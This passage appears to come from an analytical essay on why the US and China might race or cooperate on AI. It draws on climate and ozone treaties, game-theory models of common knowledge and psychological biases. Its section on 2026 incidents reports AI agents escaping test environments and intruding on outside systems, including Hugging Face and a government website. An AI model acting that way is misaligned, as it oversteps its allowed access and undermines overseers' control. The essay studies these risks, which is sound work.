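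The ozone layer is also a good that nobody can withhold, but protecting it had enormous benefits. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that even if the country acted alone, it would gain $1,373 billion, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. If a rival had received the same benefit at no cost, the United States would have refused to act only if k exceeded about 64.

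The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in 2000 that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. On those figures, a government would have refused to join even if it had no concern for how its gains compared with those of other states. Later research has generally found greater damage from warming, but estimates like these were the ones available at the time.

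This makes Grundig's test less decisive. The ordinary balance of costs and benefits also predicts more cooperation on ozone than on climate, and three cases are too few to separate the two explanations. After considering alternatives, Grundig made the fairly modest claim that explanations based on power "cannot be ignored". Concern about relative gains plausibly made a climate deal that was already unattractive harder to accept.

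Such concerns may also affect payments between countries. *Neoclassical realism and international climate change politics* (2014) argues that rich states may hold back on climate finance partly because they might later need those resources at home. States leading in AI could raise the same objection to an agreement that shared profits or computing power with a country that is behind, and they could object more strongly if that country were a military rival.

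### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of states accepting costly limits to prevent a global danger. In September 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, and every UN member eventually joined. The parties have since eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances.

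Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established the full effects of ozone loss, and when estimates still varied widely. But a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to regulate. The largest, the American firm DuPont, expected to sell substitutes and came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Consumers could keep their refrigerators, because manufacturers only needed to use a different chemical.

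The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, explain that if such restrictions cost each country more than it gains by free riding, every country wants to join, provided the others do. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to help developing countries switch from CFCs. This mattered to China and India, which both joined afterwards.

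Trade penalties are harder to use against greenhouse gases, because nearly everything a country exports involves some emissions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that penalties strong enough to enforce a treaty modelled on Kyoto might be neither credible nor legitimate, and proposes separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The parties to the Montreal Protocol made one such agreement in 2016, an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022.

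*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports laboratory experiments in which linking trade to a public good could help or hurt, depending on how much players stood to gain from cooperating on each. A badly chosen penalty can do damage because players who fail to cooperate on the public good may also lose the gains from trade.

### What experiments find about shared disasters

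Researchers can compare only a few global dangers from history, and these differ in many ways at once. In an experiment, they can change one feature of the danger and keep the rest the same.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave €40 each to students in 30 groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If a group collected at least €120, an average of €20 per person, its players kept the rest of their money. If it collected less, they faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the group.

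| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Expected amount kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures in the lower two rows are unsurprising, since paying brought the players no gain on average. The failures in the top row are more worrying, because those players knew that missing the target would probably ruin them. Cooperation would have left them with five times as much as paying nothing, yet half the groups failed, though only narrowly.

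Barrett and Dannenberg let players communicate and varied what they knew about the disaster. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €31. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1 for the group. Every chip paid each player in the group €0.05, to imitate the gradual benefits of cutting emissions. If the group bought too few chips, the disaster cost each player about €15.

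Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Players first proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, then decided privately how many chips to buy.

The table shows one player's expected payoff, assuming every player buys all ten of their cheap chips. A full share is five expensive chips when the threshold is 150, and ten when the group wants to be safe at any threshold up to 200.

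| Who buys a full share of expensive chips | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | €32.50 | €30.00 |
| Everyone except this player | €22.25 | €38.00 |
| Nobody | €20.00 | €20.00 |
| Only this player | €15.25 | €12.00 |

With a known threshold, a player who skips the expensive chips when the group is about to succeed causes the disaster and ends up €10.25 worse off. No player wants to do that, so this is an assurance game. With an uncertain threshold, each missing chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. An expensive chip then costs its buyer €1 and brings them €0.15 in lower risk and €0.05 in gradual benefits, though it is worth €2 to the group as a whole. Each player does better by leaving the expense to others, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

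The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster, and the other two each failed because one player fell far short of a pledge. All 10 groups that knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, succeeded. All 20 groups with an uncertain threshold failed. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it.

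Uncertainty also affected whether players kept their promises. When players knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When they did not know it, groups proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but contributed only about 77. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate talks, where governments agree on a goal, pledge less than it requires and may deliver less than they pledged.

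In a later experiment by the same researchers, partial knowledge of the threshold was not enough for most groups to avoid disaster. None avoided it when groups knew only that the threshold lay between 140 and 160 chips, and 40% did when the range was 145 to 155 (described in Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*).

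Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through could help a group avoid catastrophe. They had 240 people play a version of Milinski's ten-round game, with two chances to make proposals and pledges. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others at first knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of them learned a narrower range after five rounds.

| Information about the threshold | Groups that collected at least $120 |
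|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway through | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway through | 70% |

The narrow warning raised contributions in the second half. Its effect on the success rate was large but not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each row. Most players were unwilling to pay for complete safety. An average of $22 each would have covered the whole range up to $132, but only 20% of the groups that received the narrow warning collected that much.

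The players were mostly students playing for small sums, while governments have more time, better advice and far more at stake. The games also left out rivalry, because no player could use a larger balance to coerce another. The groups with an uncertain threshold failed even without rivalry, so states that worry about relative gains would probably find cooperation even harder.

### Winners and losers at home

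Free riding may not be the main obstacle to climate policy. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found the evidence for the free-riding theory weak compared with its influence. They argue that climate politics is mainly a conflict over who wins and loses from climate policy, for example between the owners and workers of coal mines and people who would gain from cleaner energy.

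According to the summary in *Comment* (Kennard and Schnakenberg, 2023), the free-riding theory implies that states match each other's policies and do nothing without an agreement to limit free riding. Several events don't fit these predictions. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, although the United States had abandoned the Kyoto Protocol. No other country left the Paris Agreement when the United States did in 2020.

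The theory does not strictly require states to match each other's cuts, because a state with enough to gain from its own cuts will make some of them whatever others do. Some evidence suggests that states do match each other, however. When Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011, its environment minister said that a treaty without limits for the United States and China could not work. But Canada was far from meeting its own target, so the minister had a domestic reason to say this.

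The Byrd-Hagel Resolution fits both explanations. Its text was about foreign competitors, but Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state, and coal companies and labour unions opposed Kyoto. Foreign free riding gave them an argument that senators from other states could accept. Companies that oppose AI regulation can use China in the same way, whether or not China would respond to American restraint.

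If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, a government may restrain its AI companies without waiting for a rival to do the same, once domestic supporters of restraint are strong enough. Domestic politics could also block an agreement that would benefit both countries. But Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence comes from climate policy, where a neighbour's emissions do not threaten a country's independence. A government that feared its rival would gain a decisive advantage from AI would have a much stronger reason to watch what that rival did.

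### How AI compares

The small number of leading AI developers helps cooperation. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, an expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €2 in total, but only €0.20 to each of ten players. If two players shared the same €2, each would get €1, which would cover the chip's cost. The United States and China would each receive a large part of the benefit from their own restraint, so they have less reason to free ride than most countries do on climate. But they are also rivals. In the two-player case, the buyer would only break even while the other player gained €1, so even a slight concern for relative gains would stop the purchase.

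AI might also do its damage sooner than climate change. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes another experiment led by Milinski, in which people cooperated less when the reward was a few weeks away and even less when it went to future generations. Leaders who expect an AI catastrophe in their lifetimes have a more personal reason to prevent it. But a sudden disaster leaves little time for warning, and the warning that helped some of Hurlstone's groups came when they still had half the game left to respond.

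Uncertainty about the threshold is a more serious problem. Climate scientists dispute where the dangerous thresholds lie but broadly agree that some exist. AI researchers do not agree on whether there is a level of capability beyond which humans would lose control, and a new algorithm could change any such level. Each government can therefore tell itself that one more model will probably be safe, just as each player in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could hold back one more chip. More research on how bad a catastrophe would be may not change this, since uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop the groups in that experiment from cooperating.

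Governments could instead agree on a limit themselves, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a model. The 2°C climate target was a limit of this kind, but it did little to change behaviour because countries that missed their pledges faced no automatic penalty. If a limit on computing power carried a penalty, like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, states would know what they would lose by crossing it, even if nobody knew where the real danger began.

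Withholding chips is an obvious candidate for such a penalty in AI, because a few companies supply the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. If the United States and China jointly refused to sell chips to countries outside an agreement, this might work well against smaller developers. It would be less useful between the two powers, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China. A threat to cut off sales has therefore lost much of its force, and China would want the existing restrictions lifted in return for joining.

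Cheap substitutes for dangerous AI would do the most to help states cooperate. If an alignment method added very little to developers' costs, states could give up the dangerous product and keep most of its benefits, as they did when new refrigerants replaced CFCs. At present the available substitute is slower progress, and asking states to accept that is closer to asking a country to use less energy in 1997, when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted.

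Governments would find it harder to slow AI development than to cut emissions, because AI has military value. A country that cut its emissions under Kyoto risked losing some of its steel industry to a competitor, but one that slowed its AI development could fear for its ability to defend itself. Its sensitivity to a rival's relative gains, k in Grieco's formula, would therefore be much larger. Governments would have to fear an AI catastrophe correspondingly more than they have feared climate change, and enough to accept losses that they have mostly refused to accept for the climate.

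## Why shared risk must be common knowledge

Two governments that each fear an AI catastrophe enough to slow down could still race if neither knows that the other is afraid. The argument from shared catastrophe partly allows for this, because its fourth premise requires each government to know that the others believe in the danger. Game theorists have found that even this knowledge may not be enough to stop the race.

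Suppose American and Chinese analysts each conclude, in secret, that racing has a 20% chance of ruining everyone. Both governments fear the danger, but each may think the other is unconcerned. Now suppose each steals the other's assessment. Each then knows that the other is afraid, but neither admits the theft, so Washington still believes that Beijing expects the United States to race. Washington may therefore expect Beijing to race in response, and race too. The danger is common knowledge only if both governments know of it, know that the other knows, know that the other knows this, and so on. An event that both governments witness together can create common knowledge, but spying rarely does, because governments hide what their spies learn.

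In the payoff example, when the risk is 20% whether one state races or both do, a state that holds back does better by 20 if its rival also holds back, but worse by 72 if its rival races. If x is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worthwhile only if:

20x > 72(1 − x)

So x must exceed 72/92, or about 78%. A government can be certain of the danger and still have an x below 78% because it is unsure what its rival believes. Each government's own fear would be enough only if joining a rival's race added so much danger that restraint was best whatever the rival did.

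### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) is the classic demonstration that people can share a great deal of knowledge without having common knowledge. Two players face one of two possible situations, and only one learns which. Their computers then exchange automatic confirmations until a message is lost.

The game also works with the earlier AI payoffs. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is either 10%, in which case a state always does better to race, or 20%, in which case each does best to copy the other. The odds are 51 to 49 in favour of the lower risk, the same as for the two situations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only Washington learns the true figure. If it is 20%, Washington's computer sends Beijing a warning, Beijing's computer confirms receipt, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has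 a 1% chance of being lost.

If the risk is 10%, Washington sends no warning and races. When Beijing receives no warning, either the risk is 10% (a 51% chance) or the risk is 20% and the warning was lost (0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%). Beijing is therefore about 99% sure that the risk is 10%, so it races.

Now suppose Washington has sent a warning and received no confirmation. Either the warning went missing (1%) or Beijing's confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, so there is a 50.3% chance that Beijing heard nothing and is racing. Washington can be at most 49.7% sure that Beijing will hold back. It needs to be 78% sure, so it races.

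If Beijing has received the warning and sent a confirmation but hears nothing more, there is again a 50.3% chance that its own message was lost. Beijing knows that Washington would then race, having received no confirmation, so Beijing races too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. The computers send about 100 messages on average before one fails, so both governments race even though they usually know the danger and have confirmed this dozens of times.

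The result depends on how much trust restraint requires. In Katzke and Futerman's first set of payoffs, a state needed to be only about 11% sure that its rival would hold back. A state with that threshold could hold back after sending a single warning and getting no reply, because the 49.7% chance that the warning arrived and the reply was lost is well above 11%.

### Small private doubts

Governments are unlikely to exchange endless automatic messages, but they are very likely to make slightly different estimates of the same danger. Game theorists call this a global game, in which each player receives its own slightly inaccurate information about the payoffs and knows that the other does too.

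Suppose each government's estimate of the risk can be wrong by up to one percentage point, and one government estimates 20%. It knows that the true risk is at least 19%, above the one-in-six level where mutual restraint becomes stable. It also knows that its rival's estimate is at least 18%, so the rival must also know that the risk is above one in six. But a rival with an estimate of 18% could not rule out that the first government's estimate was 16%, and a government with that estimate would certainly race.

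This small doubt can lead governments with higher estimates to race too. A government whose estimate is just above one in six gains almost nothing from mutual restraint and sees about a 50% chance that its rival has a lower estimate and will race, so it races. A government with a slightly higher estimate has to allow for this and may race as well. The chain continues as long as restraint requires more than 50% confidence that the rival will also hold back. The table shows where the chain stops if a second racer does not add to the risk.

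| Risk of catastrophe | Gain from restraint if the rival restrains | Loss from restraint if the rival races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 2 | 74.7 | 97% |
| 20% | 20 | 72 | 78% |
| 25% | 50 | 67.5 | 57% |
| 30% | 80 | 63 | 44% |

The confidence needed falls to 50% when the risk is about 27.5%. Private doubts therefore raise the danger needed for restraint from about 17% to about 27.5%, even if each government's estimate is very accurate. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) shows that, as the errors shrink towards zero, players in two-player games like this one end up making the "risk-dominant" choice, the one that is better against a rival who is equally likely to do either thing. Here that choice is racing, which is "safe" only in that its payoff depends less on the rival.

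Shared evidence could solve this problem, but more accurate secret research by each government would not. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the result depends on how precise the players' shared information is compared with their private information. If the shared information is precise enough, both racing and restraint are possible again.

### Do governments need endless confirmation?

People cooperate every day without an infinite chain of knowledge. Two friends who agree by email to meet for lunch still go, even if nobody answered the last "see you there". Rubinstein presented the game as a paradox, and its conclusion requires both players to reason backwards through dozens of steps and expect each other to do the same. If players reason through only a few steps, they can coordinate once enough messages have arrived.

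The paradox also depends on the exchange having no fixed end. If the governments agreed in advance on one warning and no reply, Washington would be 99% sure that its warning had arrived, and Beijing would know that Washington had sent it. Both could then hold back. One warning and one reply would also work if both sides knew that no more messages would follow.

The two sides also don't have to be certain. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that near-certainty can replace knowledge. In the example, it would be enough for each government to be at least 90% sure that the risk was 20%, at least 90% sure that the other was that sure, and so on. The figure is higher than 78% because an unsure government must also allow for the chance that the risk is only 10%, when racing would be better. A summit or a joint announcement can plausibly create this shared confidence without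 anyone thinking through the steps.

*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when groups of more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) cite experiments with much simpler games, in which players still often missed the outcome that was best for all of them. They also describe a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting makes sense only for someone who is at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept, and they expect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

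The counterargument therefore weakens the requirement without removing it. Governments do not need infinite chains of knowledge, but they do need good reason to think that a rival understands the danger and expects them to act on it. Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

### Knowing how strong the rival is

A government that learns its rival is afraid has more reason to hold back, but learning how capable its rival's AI is can give it less reason to. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains this with a model in which two states start with different research capabilities and each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Each unit of safety reduces a state's performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety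 level. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus a number representing the enmity between the two states if its rival wins safely.

When both states know each other's capabilities and the slightest lead decides the race, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk. If it is only 0.09 ahead, it cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

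If capabilities are secret, a strong state assumes it is probably ahead and takes more care, while a weak one cuts corners. Revealing capabilities eases the race if the states turn out to be far apart and intensifies it if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness reduces the danger overall unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. In one example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy once a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65% chance of winning.

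Historical cases illustrate the model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race.

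Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviets had proved their lead in missiles. That is hard to believe, because the Soviets did prove a lead in space by launching Sputnik, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. In their model, the researchers explain this by treating the two countries as close competitors, since the first American satellite followed four months later. But American leaders could not have known that in advance. The cases are more useful as illustrations of the mechanism than as tests of it.

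This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that openness helps firms keep to a slower pace, because the two models differ. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, whereas states in the Emery-Xu model choose their safety levels once. A government therefore benefits from seeing whether its rival is keeping to an agreed pace, but learning that the rival is just behind may make the government want to go faster, especially if it expects a small lead to become decisive.

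### Warnings from scientists and employees

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The scientists saw each other sign, so the concern became common knowledge within the group. The US and Chinese governments could both read the statement, but Washington could learn little about what Xi believed from a Chinese professor's signature.

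*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Employees who had worried privately could now see how many colleagues agreed with them, and so could their managers. Chinese officials could learn from the letter that many people inside the companies wanted the option of a slower pace, but it gave them no evidence that the White House wanted the same.

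In an essay that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and argued for keeping American restrictions on chip sales to China. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry responded by criticizing "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described the essay as a Cold War playbook. Everyone could see that Beijing had received the warning, but the response gave American officials a public reason to doubt that Beijing had taken it seriously.

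### What the incidents made public

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments gave governments something more concrete to discuss. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the victim in one case, had its own timeline of about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, so a sceptical government did not have to rely on OpenAI's word. The UN's scientific panel on AI then published its own account as world leaders gathered in New York in September, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). By then, each government had good reason to assume that the other knew what had happened.

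Other incidents became public less evenly. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests. Much of what other governments knew about these cases depended on what the companies chose to disclose. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not tell reporters about the June intrusion into a government website until 23 September. Before then, the intrusion could not serve as a shared warning, even if other governments had learned of it privately.

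Governments can also agree more easily on what happened than on what it means. One official may see an escaped agent as an early case of loss of control, while another may see it as the result of a company's poor security. Bessent blamed the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's managers, which suggests an ordinary failure that better managers could prevent. Two governments can have common knowledge of the incident without either knowing whether or how the other has revised its estimate of the danger.

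### The Security Council briefing

American and Chinese representatives heard the same warnings in the same room on 23 September 2026, when France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Altman told the Council "we could lose control of the future to AI". Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence.

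The meeting made both the warnings and the disagreement about how to respond common knowledge among the governments present. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development. Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. A Chinese official who heard this would have had less reason than before the meeting to be 78% sure of American restraint.

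The Chinese public received a milder version of the warnings. Xinhua's English-language report, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), relayed Bengio's and Amodei's fears about loss of control. Its Chinese-language report summed up all the invited speakers in one sentence, saying that rapid AI development brings risks and regulatory challenges. It also reported that the United States had refused to pause. Chinese diplomats had heard the full speeches, so the milder coverage may not have affected what the two governments knew about each other. It could matter if Chinese leaders later had to explain to the public why they were slowing down.

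The briefing also mixed information about danger with information about capabilities. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Council his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. An American official could take this as a reason to fear accidents or to worry about losing customers to China.

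### Leaders' statements and joint tests

A statement by the two leaders would come closest to what the theory requires, because each would see the other commit to it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the Washington summit that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries in order to create political space. At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up the incident channel, through which each government could learn what the other knows about an accident. But ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Their support for minimum guardrails in November brought their public positions closer, but neither said how dangerous he thought a race would be.

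Joint testing could give both governments the same evidence. If American and Chinese specialists tested a model together, each team would see the results and know that the other team had seen them. Either government would then find it harder to dismiss the findings as propaganda, or to suspect the other of privately doing so. Bengio's proposal for a common definition of AI incidents would help them describe the results in the same terms. There is no public sign that the two governments have tested a model together. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would help each government examine its own models, but would not by itself show either government what the other had found.

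Tests of the most advanced systems would also reveal how capable those systems are, which could intensify the race if the two sides were close. The governments could avoid this by testing a model that anyone can download, as they already can with many Chinese models. But an older or weaker model may not misbehave in the ways that most worry researchers, and its good behaviour could reassure both governments too much.

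## Why governments weigh rivals more heavily than accidents of their own making

Two governments can hear the same warning about AI and still treat each other as the more urgent danger. Psychologists and political scientists have described several tendencies that could lead governments to do this, and the way governments divide up their work may contribute. Treating the rival as more urgent may also be reasonable.

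### Risks that people choose

People tolerate more danger from activities they choose and feel able to control. In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

The evidence for the number is weak. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and found that the curve for involuntary risks was based on four data points. One was natural disasters, which have no benefit, so Starr had placed it on the benefit scale arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted new curves, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, which rules out any fixed ratio between them. They still thought that personal control was important in determining which risks people accept.

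*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes surveys in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. Lay people gave extra weight to hazards that seemed involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic.

A misaligned superintelligence has all of these qualities, so Slovic's findings suggest that the public would fear it more than the odds alone justify. *Risk Within Reason* likewise argues that society often gives too much weight to frontier technologies whose dangers are hard to estimate. Officials, however, chose to support their country's AI programme and believe they can give it orders, so its risks may feel voluntary to them, while a rival's programme is something that others impose on them. Bessent's remark that AI laboratories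 could slow down whenever they wanted expresses this kind of confidence.

### Dangers that nobody has experienced

People also tend to neglect a rare danger if they learn about it from experience. In a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig, Elke Weber and two colleagues, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some read a description of the odds, and 36% of them took the gamble. Others learned the odds by pressing two buttons to see sample results, as often as they liked, and 72% of them took it. Weber, a psychologist, used this finding in a 2006 article to explain why global warming did not frighten people more.

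Small samples explain much of the difference. People typically pressed each button about seven times, and someone who samples a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In the same way, a government would probably see no AI catastrophe during its time in office, even if the annual risk added up to a serious danger over 20 years. But officials deal with rivals' spies, tariffs and military exercises every week.

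Weber also suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. If so, a government that grows more alarmed about China may become less alarmed about its own laboratories, even if the laboratories have not changed.

### Suspicion abroad and confidence at home

*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) lists seven psychological biases and argues that all of them tend to make hawkish advice more persuasive than it deserves. One is the illusion of control. In an experiment the paper cites, people given a button came to believe that it largely determined the colour on a screen, although a computer was choosing it. Under stress, people more strongly prefer strategies that make them feel in control. Each side in a competition tends to think the result depends mainly on its own efforts.

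Governments can also focus on rivals because of the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. They assumed that the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew that someone else had assigned the position. An American official making this mistake may see China's AI programme as proof of a wish to dominate, and overlook the possibility that China is reacting to the American programme. Chinese officials can make the same mistake about the American programme.

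Expertise does not reliably protect people from these errors. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which professional financial analysts were as overconfident about their own field as students were. They also report that students who had learned about the attribution error still made it.

*Bad World* (Johnson and Tierney, 2019) offers the most direct explanation for why governments fear rivals more than accidents. It argues that people give extra weight to bad news about others and good news about themselves. Leaders who do this exaggerate foreign threats and are overconfident about dealing with them. In the 1930s, for example, British officials overestimated the likely damage from German air raids by a factor of 25. Reassuring news about rivals has much less effect. When the Soviet Union cut its conventional forces in the 1950s and 1960s, Washington did not come to see its motives more favourably.

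Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, may be especially strong in the state that is ahead. People facing a certain loss often prefer to gamble, and Johnson and Tierney cite President Lyndon Johnson's escalation in Vietnam as an example. A leading state that slows down is certain to lose some of its lead, but it can keep that lead by racing and risking catastrophe.

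Not all the historical evidence shows a bias towards hawkish decisions. An article in American Heritage objects that British and French generals badly underestimated their chances against Hitler between 1936 and 1939, and that politicians were eager to listen to them. Kahneman and Renshon accept that suspicion of Hitler was justified. Their claim is about the average effect of the biases, and they say that nobody can prove a bias caused any particular decision.

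### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Elected leaders may also neglect accidents because preventing them wins few votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness had no measurable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented an estimated $15 of future damage. The government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election, but 5 cents before the 2004 election.

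Voters may not have heard about the preparedness spending. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicize their prevention work, so voters cannot reward them for it.

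The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody would be left to provide relief after human extinction. But a president who slowed AI development could never show that a catastrophe would otherwise have happened, while one who raced could point to a lead over China. The survey gives some reason to hope that voters would reward prevention if politicians talked about it. In September 2026, former president Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on a plan for AI safety.

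### Agencies that watch rivals

Presidents receive a lot of information about rivals because governments pay many people to collect it. The United States has 18 intelligence organizations and spent about $106 billion on them in the 2024 fiscal year. That year Congress provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department that tested advanced models. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since the intelligence agencies cover every country and every kind of threat. Still, uncovering a secret Chinese project is part of an intelligence officer's job, and few officials are responsible for warning that an American project could go disastrously wrong.

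The United States gave even its AI Safety Institute the job of monitoring rivals. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries as well as American ones. That September the center published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

News of accidents can also fail to reach a country's leaders. In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan examined how the American military handled nuclear weapons during the Cold War and found many close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed aircraft believing that war had begun. An officer drove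 onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan argued that organizations learn too little from near-accidents. People who report mistakes risk blame, commanders want to protect their unit's reputation, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. Leaders may therefore hear that the safeguards worked when in fact they nearly failed.

The physicist Richard Feynman found an extreme case of this at NASA after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

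Warnings about AI reach governments less directly because they usually start inside private companies. ABC News reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he saw as reckless risks. A senior safety researcher at the company wrote on X that there was a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. The post was public, but it lacked the authority of an intelligence assessment, and no official had a duty to respond to it.

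### The bomb and the atmosphere

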